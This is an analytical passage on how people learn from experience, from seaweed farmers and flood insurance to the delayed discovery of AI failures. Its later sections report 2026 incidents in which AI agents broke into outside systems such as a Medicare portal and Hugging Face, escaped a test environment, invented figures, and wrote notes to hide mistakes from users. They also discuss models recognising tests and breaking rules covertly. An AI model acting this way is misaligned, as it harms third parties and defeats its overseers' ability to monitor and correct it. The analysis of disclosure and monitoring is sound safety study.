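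The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers to find out whether pod size mattered. For 65 of them, interviewers sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large, and planted each size separately. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights that covered a wider range. Switching from his average size to his best one would have raised the median farmer's income by an estimated 7 percent in the first group and 38 percent in the second. Farmers were much better at choosing the distance between pods, which nearly all of them had an opinion about. For 80 percent of those tested, the better of two distances was 15 centimetres, which was already the average.

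The farmers watched or helped as the interviewers planted, weighed and recorded the seaweed, so they had access to all the data. When the interviewers came back during the next crop cycle, they found no significant change in pod size. They then gave each farmer a table of his own results, broken down by pod size, and told him which size had earned the most. Two months later, the share of trial farmers who reported changing their methods had risen by 16 percentage points relative to a control group, where 11 percent reported doing so. Their pods had grown by about 7 grams relative to the control group's, which averaged 95 grams.

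The effect on pod size is uncertain by itself, since it was significant only at the 10 percent level in one analysis and not even at that level in another. The contrast between how farmers responded to the raw data and to the table is clearer, with p-values of 0.003 in the first analysis and 0.015 in the second. These are the chances of seeing a contrast at least that large if the table had no effect. Nobody measured the farmers' later incomes, so the gains of 7 and 38 percent are only forecasts.

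Other explanations could account for part of the result. Farmers knew they would get a summary later, so they had less reason to study the raw numbers. The table also came with a recommendation, and some farmers may simply have followed it. Hanna and colleagues doubt that they took it on trust, since only about 10 percent of farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of a government or charity, compared with about 40 percent who would do so because of results on other plots. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because the same farmers had chosen the distance between pods well.

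Distance may be easier to learn about than size because a farmer can still see the gaps between pods at harvest. Each pod has grown by then, so he would have to remember its original size for five weeks. Even a short delay can hide the connection between a choice and its result if nobody writes the choice down.

Hanna and colleagues think managers miss things in the same way. They cite an experiment in Indian textile factories by Bloom and others, in which free consulting raised productivity by 17 percent. Much of the advice was about practices such as recording defects for each design and clearing rubbish off the factory floor. The managers could have learned from their own records that a clean floor mattered, because some days were cleaner than others. But the consultants changed many things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from managers noticing what they had missed.

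### Fevers that weren't malaria

A farmer can find out how big a pod is by weighing it, but a patient with a fever needs a test to find out whether she has malaria. In many poor countries she can't get one, and people often take malaria drugs for illnesses the drugs don't treat.

Suppose the old drug ends a malaria fever within three days half the time, and a new drug either does no better or succeeds 95 percent of the time. Other fevers end within three days half the time, whatever the patient takes. If everyone who takes the new drug has malaria, a quick recovery is 1.9 times as probable if the drug is better than if it is not. If only four in ten have malaria, a quick recovery is only 1.36 times as probable, and neighbours need roughly seven times as many reports to become equally confident that the new drug works better.

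*Learning, Misallocation, and Technology Adoption*, by Achyuta Adhvaryu (2014), looks for this effect in a pilot study of a new malaria therapy in Tanzania. The data include people's choices of treatment, how long their fevers lasted, and blood slides that show who really had malaria. People learned more from others, and were more likely to adopt the therapy, when fewer of those around them had been misdiagnosed. The blood slides are the study's main strength because they reveal misdiagnoses that patients couldn't see. But misdiagnoses weren't randomly assigned, so places with fewer of them may also have had better clinics or more malaria, and either could have led more people to adopt the therapy.

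A later programme in rural Kenya changed how people were diagnosed, by encouraging them to use rapid malaria tests and subsidising the recommended drugs only for those who tested positive. Maffioli, Saran and colleagues report that people became more confident in the test. This fits the idea that people learn more about a treatment when the people taking it have the disease it treats. But the programme offered tests and cheaper drugs together, so either might have contributed to the change in beliefs.

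Other people's fevers could hide the benefit of a good drug in Tanzania, much as ordinary heart attacks hid the harm from Vioxx.

### Deworming in Kenya

People can also learn accurately what a treatment did for its users and still give it up, even though it helps everybody. Drugs against intestinal worms help the child who takes them and reduce the spread of worms to other children.

Suppose each child in a village is ill for ten days a month. Half of the children then take the drug, after which the treated children are ill for four days a month and the untreated children for five. A parent who compares the two groups sees a benefit of one day, although the programme has spared every child at least five days of illness. As with leaded petrol, the effect spreads to neighbours, but here it is a benefit instead of a harm.

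Kremer and Miguel (2007), in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, studied a Kenyan deworming programme that reached schools in random order. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary, also called *The Illusion of Sustainability*, researchers asked households in 2001 which friends and relatives they talked to most often about child health, and how closely those people were linked to the schools reached early. Because the order of the schools was random, the amount of experience each household's friends had with the drugs was also largely random.

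People were less likely to take deworming drugs if more of their contacts, or their contacts' contacts, had been exposed to deworming. They were also more likely to call the drugs "not effective", according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. One explanation is that families had expected too much of the drugs and corrected their beliefs when they heard how little the drugs had done for each user.

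Lower take-up could also mean that people understood the wider benefit well. A parent who knows that other children's treatment will protect her own child has less reason to get her child treated. J-PAL notes that the effect was especially large among families who knew more about deworming, which fits either explanation. The belief that the drugs were ineffective is better evidence of learning from results, but both processes probably lowered take-up.

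Other parts of the programme suggest that families placed a low value on the drugs. Take-up fell by 80 percent when they had to pay part of the cost. Public health lectures, wall charts and teacher training did not change their behaviour, and neither did asking people to promise in advance to take the drugs. Because the early schools were chosen at random, this study provides better evidence of cause and effect than most of the others. But its result depends on a treatment whose benefits go largely to other people, so it gives no reason to expect word of mouth to turn people against treatments in general.

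### Floods that people forget

Floods are rare in any one place but obvious when they happen. US homeowners can buy flood insurance from a federal programme, and its records show how they respond to floods.

Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) matched these records with large regional floods across the country. The share of people with insurance jumped in the year after a flood, then steadily declined to its earlier level. The increase was 8 percent in data from 1980 to 2007, according to Insurance Journal's *How to Increase Flood Insurance Take-Up Using Behavioral Economics Insights* (2021). The rise in policies remains statistically significant for nine years after a flood, according to Insurance Business' *Plugging the flood insurance protection gap with behavioral economics*.

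Take-up also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. News of a disaster can therefore influence people who did not experience it directly.

A household with a complete memory would still want insurance almost as much nine years after a flood as just after it. Suppose it knows of one flood in the past 100 years and expects floods at that rate. Another flood this year raises its estimate from 1 percent a year to 2 in 101, or about 2 percent. After nine dry years the estimate is 2 in 110, or 1.8 percent. If the household counted only the last ten years, its estimate would jump to 10 percent after the flood and drop to zero ten years later.

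Gallagher concludes that the records best fit people who draw sensible conclusions from the floods they know about, but who forget past floods or never heard of them. The decline would be the same whether homeowners stopped thinking about a flood or sold their houses to people who weren't there. In an article for the London School of Economics, Gallagher adds that homeowners seem to give little weight to floods from many years ago, even though detailed official maps summarise the risk.

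Some of the increase may have nothing to do with learning. Many homeowners in high-risk areas are supposed to have flood insurance as a condition of their mortgage, and a flood may prompt lenders to check. Some federal disaster aid also requires recipients to buy a policy. To understand voluntary demand better, Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) examined areas with no insurance requirement as well as high-risk areas that have one. Neither the mortgage rule nor the aid rule easily explains why people bought insurance in towns that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had.

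### Rare events in the laboratory

Nobody knows the true risk of a flood on a particular street, so it is hard to say exactly how much insurance people there should buy. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the odds.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a gamble in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). People who read a description of the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while people who learned by trying the options tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they really were.

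Barron and Erev had found the same tendency in 2003, in experiments where people chose repeatedly and saw the result each time. In one, the options were a sure loss of 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average, but people chose it 60 percent of the time. When the same amounts were gains, the gamble was slightly better, but people chose it only 28 percent of the time. In both cases they gave too little weight to the rare outcome.

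Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that people may simply not have seen enough rare outcomes. If someone takes a one-in-ten gamble five times, there is a 59 percent chance that the rare outcome never appears. A person who then ignores it is reasoning correctly from a small sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

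The two explanations have different remedies. If small samples are the only problem, people who pool their results, like the village that keeps a running total of its disasters, should choose well. If people also give too little weight to the rare outcomes they do see, a larger sample will help less, and somebody has to calculate the risk for them. A household choosing without help would probably take too much risk under either explanation.

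These experiments use small stakes, and the rare outcome appears on a screen moments after the choice. A one-in-ten event is also common compared with a serious accident, a risk that most people have only accident-free experience to judge from. The results suggest the direction of the error but not its size when the harm is a flood or an explosion. People who rely on a few recent results would give a rare event too little weight most of the time but react strongly just after it happens, which is consistent with homeowners rushing to buy insurance after a flood.

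### Near misses

People could learn about disasters much sooner if they also learned from events that almost became disasters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance.

Suppose a factory press slips once in 1,000 uses if its guard is sound and once in 100 if the guard is faulty, and that one slip in ten injures the operator. A slip that injures nobody is ten times as likely with a faulty guard, so it should multiply the odds of a fault by 10. But if the factory records only injuries, it counts that slip as another safe use, which multiplies the odds by about 0.999. A manager who relies on these records therefore becomes very slightly more confident that the guard is sound, when he should become much less confident.

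Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes. They propose that people who know about near misses therefore feel less at risk and take more risks than people who don't. In one of their experiments, all participants saw data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. This design separated the risk participants could calculate from the risk they felt.

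It is sometimes reasonable to feel a little safer after surviving a danger. A ship that comes through a storm provides some evidence that such storms are survivable if nobody knows how dangerous they are, but almost none if the odds are already well known. The mistake is to treat luck as proof of safety and overlook how close the ship came to sinking.

In experiments with imagined storms, including a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig, Tinsley and colleagues found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but that it can prompt them to take precautions when it reminds them how easily things could have gone wrong. How somebody describes an event may therefore matter as much as whether they report it. These experiments can't show how often real managers interpret near misses in each way, especially when colleagues and accident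 investigators can correct them.

### How the people compare with the models

In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, newcomers could learn which boiler was better from only two informants each, and the median pineapple farmer also had two contacts. His village met two of the model's main requirements, because farmers used different amounts of fertiliser and a contact's harvest showed both what he had chosen and what he had earned. But some farmers reacted to a single lucky harvest, as Ellison and Fudenberg's gardeners did. A fully rational listener would have given more weight to what most experienced growers were doing.

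The seaweed farmers were more like the farmers in Wolitzky's model, who see results but not the choices that led to them, except that the seaweed farmers missed their own choices. In Tanzania, reports about the malaria drug still contained some information, so Banerjee and Fudenberg's theorem could hold, but learning would take longer. The theorem could also hold in Kenya, and families might still give up deworming, because it is only about benefits to the people who choose. Homeowners remember further back than the gardeners, but not far enough to learn about floods that come once a century. The models with rational listeners don't cover a manager who counts a near miss as a success, because those listeners always know how probable each result is under each hypothesis.

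Most of these studies recorded how people responded over a few months or years, while the theorems describe where a population ends up after unlimited time. The flood records cover 28 years, but if each community flooded once a century on average, about three in four would not have flooded in that time.

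## How visible are the failures of AI systems?

A pineapple grower can see what his neighbour harvested. Someone who uses an AI system can check a sum or a date, but often can't tell whether the system saved an hour or gave candid advice. Users who report honestly may therefore be honestly wrong, and much of the evidence that would correct them is in records that only the developer can read. (As before, calculations without a named source are worked examples, and any figures they assume are invented.)

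### Do users notice?

Programmers are well placed to judge an AI tool, because they use it all day and can see whether their programs run. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers could tell if AI saved them time. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

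Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 percent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI.

A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so he never sees how long it would have taken the other way. He can only compare the time it took with a guess. A colleague who asked one of the sixteen developers would probably have heard that AI saved about a fifth of the time. Asking all of them would have made her more confident in the same wrong answer, because averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share.

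The trial was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. The tools have also improved. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4 percent less for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

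METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, and calls its data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the chance of having to do them without it. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, even if developers' general impression in the first trial was wrong.

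The slowdown of early 2025 is weak evidence about today's tools. The gap between programmers' impressions and the measurements is the more lasting result, but it is becoming harder to check. If every programmer uses AI, there will be no results from working without it, just as there were no results for heat pumps on the street where everyone bought gas boilers.

### When users like the fault

Sometimes users like the faulty behaviour. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

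OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped cause the problem, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

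Suppose users approve of 80 percent of a flattering model's answers and 70 percent of a candid model's. A company that treats approval as a measure of quality will choose the flattering model, and a larger trial will make it more confident in that choice. Approval is more misleading here than it was with the garage that replaced sound engines, whose customers were no happier than an honest garage's.

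OpenAI finished releasing the update to all users on Friday 25 April, watched early use over the weekend, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Wide release revealed in three days what the trial had missed, but only by exposing a very large number of people to the fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People could recognise this fault by reading a few answers, whereas a model that gave slightly worse advice about a marriage or a career, without the flattery, might please users for years.

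### The sepsis alarm

Doctors had the same difficulty with a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the program, provided by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the program's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

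In every 100 hospital stays, about 7 patients developed sepsis and 18 set off an alert from Epic's program. Only about 2 of those 18 had sepsis, so the program missed two thirds of the cases. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and the 76 to 83 percent Epic reported.

A doctor on the ward could see that most alerts were false. She was less likely to notice the missed cases, because the program did nothing and she treated the sepsis as she would have without the program. Most of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the program flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. That is about one in every 210 hospital stays, so a doctor would need to follow hundreds of patients before she could tell whether the program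 helped.

Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the program to the hospital, as the company expects customers to do. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the program and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A program that raises its score when a doctor orders antibiotics will seem accurate, even though it is only repeating what the doctor already suspects.

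Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later tested how much of the original program's accuracy depended on scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. When they used only earlier scores, its rankings of patients were close to random. This had not become public despite years of use in hundreds of hospitals. The researchers found it because they had the score, the time of each treatment and the eventual diagnosis for the same patients.

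### What only the developer can see

In hospitals, outsiders can at least obtain both an AI system's predictions and the results, but usually only the user and the company can read conversations with a chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of ChatGPT's users showed signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the estimates into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

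| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 |
| explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
| strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one row. A user who asked ten others about their week would have a 99.3 percent chance of finding nobody in the first row, even if everyone answered frankly, but a company that can search every conversation can find hundreds of thousands of people in that row.

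These figures measure signs of distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people are in crisis in any given week, and some of them would message a chatbot however it replied. As with Vioxx, researchers trying to measure the harm would have to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT or who use a different version.

The company also has incomplete evidence, because it can see the conversation but usually not what the person did afterwards. The person's family may see what they did, but not the conversation. A coroner might see both, but only for one case at a time.

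Even the estimated shares are fragile, because rare events are hard to count by machine. Suppose that 0.07 percent of users really are in the first group, and that a detector finds 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. It will flag 0.16 percent of users, and most of those will be false alarms. If it wrongly flags two in 1,000, the flagged share rises to 0.26 percent, although nothing about the users has changed. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that later ones may not be comparable.

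The company also estimates that a newer model's replies fell short of its guidelines 65 to 80 percent less often. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, who agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. This is a serious attempt at measurement, but the company wrote the guidelines and chose the sample, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the company holds the conversations.

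### How long outsiders waited in 2026

A conversation that goes badly may leave no trace outside the AI company. Several developers had another kind of failure in 2026, when their AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) entered other organisations' systems without permission. These cases have identifiable dates and victims, so researchers can measure the disclosure lag, the time between a failure and the day outsiders learn of it.

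OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of models doing things the company had not intended. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* give dates for several of the incidents. The table combines three of these incidents with the year's other main ones.

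| What happened | Date | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model put a file on the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki | spring 2026 | unclear | early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic models breached outside organisations during tests | from April | unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
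| An OpenAI model used an access key without permission, then invented figures | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Google had a breach during a test | May | unclear | September | confirmed by Google |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | by 12 August | government 10 September, public 24 September | OpenAI, then the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
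| An OpenAI model added unrelated instructions to its own notes | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | within minutes | by 25 September | OpenAI |
| Agents run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI | 20 October | unclear | Epoch AI at the time, public by 16 November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |

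The lags range from a few days to about eleven months. The discovery date and the October date in the first row come from different news reports, which appear to describe the same episode. Trajectory Labs, in the last row, is a research company that was testing another company's model. AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, says that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch AI could not confirm this.

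### Eighty-four days

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about it in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). The public heard about it 98 days later.

- For 55 days, nobody seems to have noticed. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier runs, and had documented it by 12 August.
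- For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not.
- The last 14 days passed between OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September and the prime minister's announcement.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation to give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. This is a common reason to wait, since an early report may be wrong. But the agency took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly, the portal would have been offline four weeks earlier.

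OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. It sent the email to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they opened it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. People affected by a failure can have reasons to keep it quiet, at least for a while.

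Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The prime minister said that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The harm was immediate, so the whole 98-day delay was the time people took to recognise and report it (H = 0 and R = 98 days, in the terms used earlier for DES).

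### When the victim finds out first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI notes that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The complaint also makes the allegation, which no court has tested, that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before.

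A break-in at a company with a security team is fairly easy to notice, but the first public account of this one was incomplete. On 30 July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that the incident had also reached four other public services. OpenAI published its detailed account on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Anyone who judged the incident by what was public in mid-July would have underestimated it.

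Victims of an AI system's failure may never find out about it if they aren't watching. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki that nobody was using at the time. OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The same article says the company acknowledged some other incidents, including one at the software library RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

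Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic announced breaches of three organisations, the earliest in April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. The Indian Express lists Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that reported incidents months late. OpenAI has the most rows in the table, but that doesn't prove its models fail most often. It may have run more agents, searched its records more thoroughly or attracted more attention from journalists.

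The lag on 20 September was much shorter. OpenAI noticed within minutes and published a report within days. According to the complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the run still continued for two hours until people stopped it. One quick disclosure doesn't show that lags are getting shorter, and only incidents with short lags could have become public so soon. Any other incidents from that week with a lag of three months would not have become public until late December. The same censoring made the food supplement look safe, and it makes the most recent months look better than they were.

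### The incidents behind the incidents

Every incident in the table eventually became public, so the table provides no direct evidence about those that have not. California's complaint gives a rough idea of how many there may be. California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time California sued, on 16 November, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, which is at most a third of them if the complaint is accurate.

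Not all of those 80 cases were successful attacks, as International Business Times UK points out. Some may have been minor, and OpenAI may have published the most serious ones first. An OpenAI spokesman quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* replied that the company had investigated extensively and openly, published a technical report and an independent one, and told the organisations affected. The spokesman also said that California was singling OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI company had found. California argues in its complaint that OpenAI supplied too little information for outsiders to judge.

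OpenAI searched billions of runs, so if all 80 cases came from that search, it found fewer than one per 10 million runs. At that rate, an outsider who watched 10,000 runs would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of seeing a case. OpenAI runs so many agents that it could still expect to see cases regularly.

Where OpenAI does publish rates, only OpenAI can check them. Mediafax reports one such rate, for models writing notes that told their later selves to hide mistakes from the user. Monitoring found these instructions in 2.15 percent of the notes checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent during the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The eightfold drop is encouraging if the monitoring was equally good at detecting the behavior in both models, but the rate would also have fallen if Astra hid it better. OpenAI had already begun to release Astra by the time the public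 saw these figures.

### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures so that people can learn from more than the cases they happen to hear about. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) and modelled on aviation's accident records. It accepts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news article as evidence, and editors group articles about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the world's news and separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm was plausible.

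Both are useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur. An engineer who is about to install a system for screening job applicants can look up how earlier ones went wrong. A single case is enough to show that a failure can happen, which is often what a designer needs to know.

Public databases of AI incidents are weak measures of how often things go wrong, because a failure usually has to become news before anyone records it. The developers in METR's study lost time, but there was no event for a journalist to describe. Epic's program missed 1,709 sepsis cases at Michigan, and none of them looked like an AI failure until Wong and colleagues published their study. Even after that, a database would probably record them all as one incident. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal in June, but nobody could have added the incident to a public database before September.

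A database also has no record of the uses in which nothing went wrong, so it can't supply a failure rate. The number of incidents it lists in a year depends on

uses × failures per use × share of failures that become public.

Suppose that these change as follows from one year to the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful failures per million uses | 10 | 5 |
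| Harmful failures | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that become public | 1% | 3% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 450 |

The systems now cause half as much harm per use, but total harm has grown by half and the count has grown 4.5-fold. The second row is relevant to deciding whether to use the system, and the third to deciding how many investigators a government needs, but the last row doesn't help with either decision.

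Reported AI incidents have increased quickly, but so has the use of AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025 and about 800 million in October, an increase of 60 percent. Growth in use alone could account for a rise in incidents of that size, but because the periods differ, these figures don't show that the failure rate fell.

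The number of known failures also depends on how much attention people pay to them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the attack on Hugging Face had made it search its old records. The six reports of 16 September covered behaviour from as far back as October 2025, but a chart by date of publication would put them all in a single week. Counting by the date of the event avoids that jump, but it makes the latest months look quieter than they were, because some events have not been reported yet. The count can also fall when failures have not, if journalists lose interest or companies decide that an unusual event is no longer worth announcing.

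Reported AI failures are not always independent pieces of evidence. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems, all disclosed in July and August. But Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that the three companies used the same outside firm for testing. If one weakness in that firm's arrangements contributed to several of the cases, they are weaker evidence about the industry than five separate failures would be.

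A planned study counts every run, including those without failures, so it can support an estimate of the failure rate that even hundreds of news stories can't. Cross also mentions a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8 percent, and the true rate for runs of that kind is probably between 4 and 15 percent. That range can't be taken as the rate for everyday use, because the tasks may have been unusually likely to prompt such actions.

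### When a model recognises a test

One weakness of planned tests is that some models can distinguish them from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, though they don't have to. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models secretly broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

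A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise tests. Suppose that an unsafe model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises no tests, it has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 of them, so a clean run is strong evidence that a model is safe. If it has an 80 percent chance of recognising each test, its chance of passing all 100 rises to 37 percent. If it recognises every test, it is certain to pass, just as a safe model would be. The clean run then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety, just as the payroll program's 20 years of running before 2000 were no evidence that it could handle that year.

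A failed test is still good evidence. The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were being trained or tested at the time, and OpenAI learned something about them that it could not have learned from any number of runs without failures.

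## What can bring failures to light sooner?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records that it had already held for weeks. Many failures leave such records, and people would learn of them sooner if somebody pooled more cases, shortened the wait, collected more of the reports or compared users with non-users. No single remedy does all of these. (As before, calculations without a named source are worked examples with invented figures.)

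### Searching everybody's medical claims

A doctor reports a drug reaction only if she suspects the drug. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that doesn't depend on doctors' suspicions. That system, Sentinel, relies mainly on health insurance claims. It covered 128.7 million currently insured people in April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). Each insurer keeps its own patients' records, runs a program that the centre sends out, and returns only summary results.

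Insurance claims include patients who took a drug and stayed well, so the FDA can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare users with similar non-users. Voluntary reports leave these patients out, but such reports often raise the first suspicion. For example, the FDA came across a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. It used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened to them. It combined these figures with voluntary reports and poison-centre data, and approved a new warning for all beta-blockers.

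Sentinel can also weaken a suspicion of harm. A pregnancy registry suggested that two narcolepsy drugs might cause heart defects in babies, but two Sentinel analyses found no link. Of the 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, 17 helped the FDA decide that it didn't need to act. Others contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal.

Harms that nobody suspects are harder to find. Since 2022, the FDA has also searched for any diagnosis that is unusually common among a drug's users. By the end of 2024, the results had mostly matched what clinical trials had already shown. Two searches raised alerts that the agency investigated, and it closed both after a preliminary review.

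The pilot searches covered only drugs with at least 25,000 new users. Comparing that many users with as many non-users would almost certainly reveal a harm like Vioxx's in the earlier example. But if a drug adds only 1 in 1,000 to a background risk of 1 in 100, the same comparison has about a 19 percent chance of detecting the harm.

False alarms make the task harder. If a program checks 1,000 diagnoses by the usual statistical standard, about 25 will look too common among users of a harmless drug. The FDA could demand stronger evidence, but keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent would require data on nearly three times as many users to detect the same harm.

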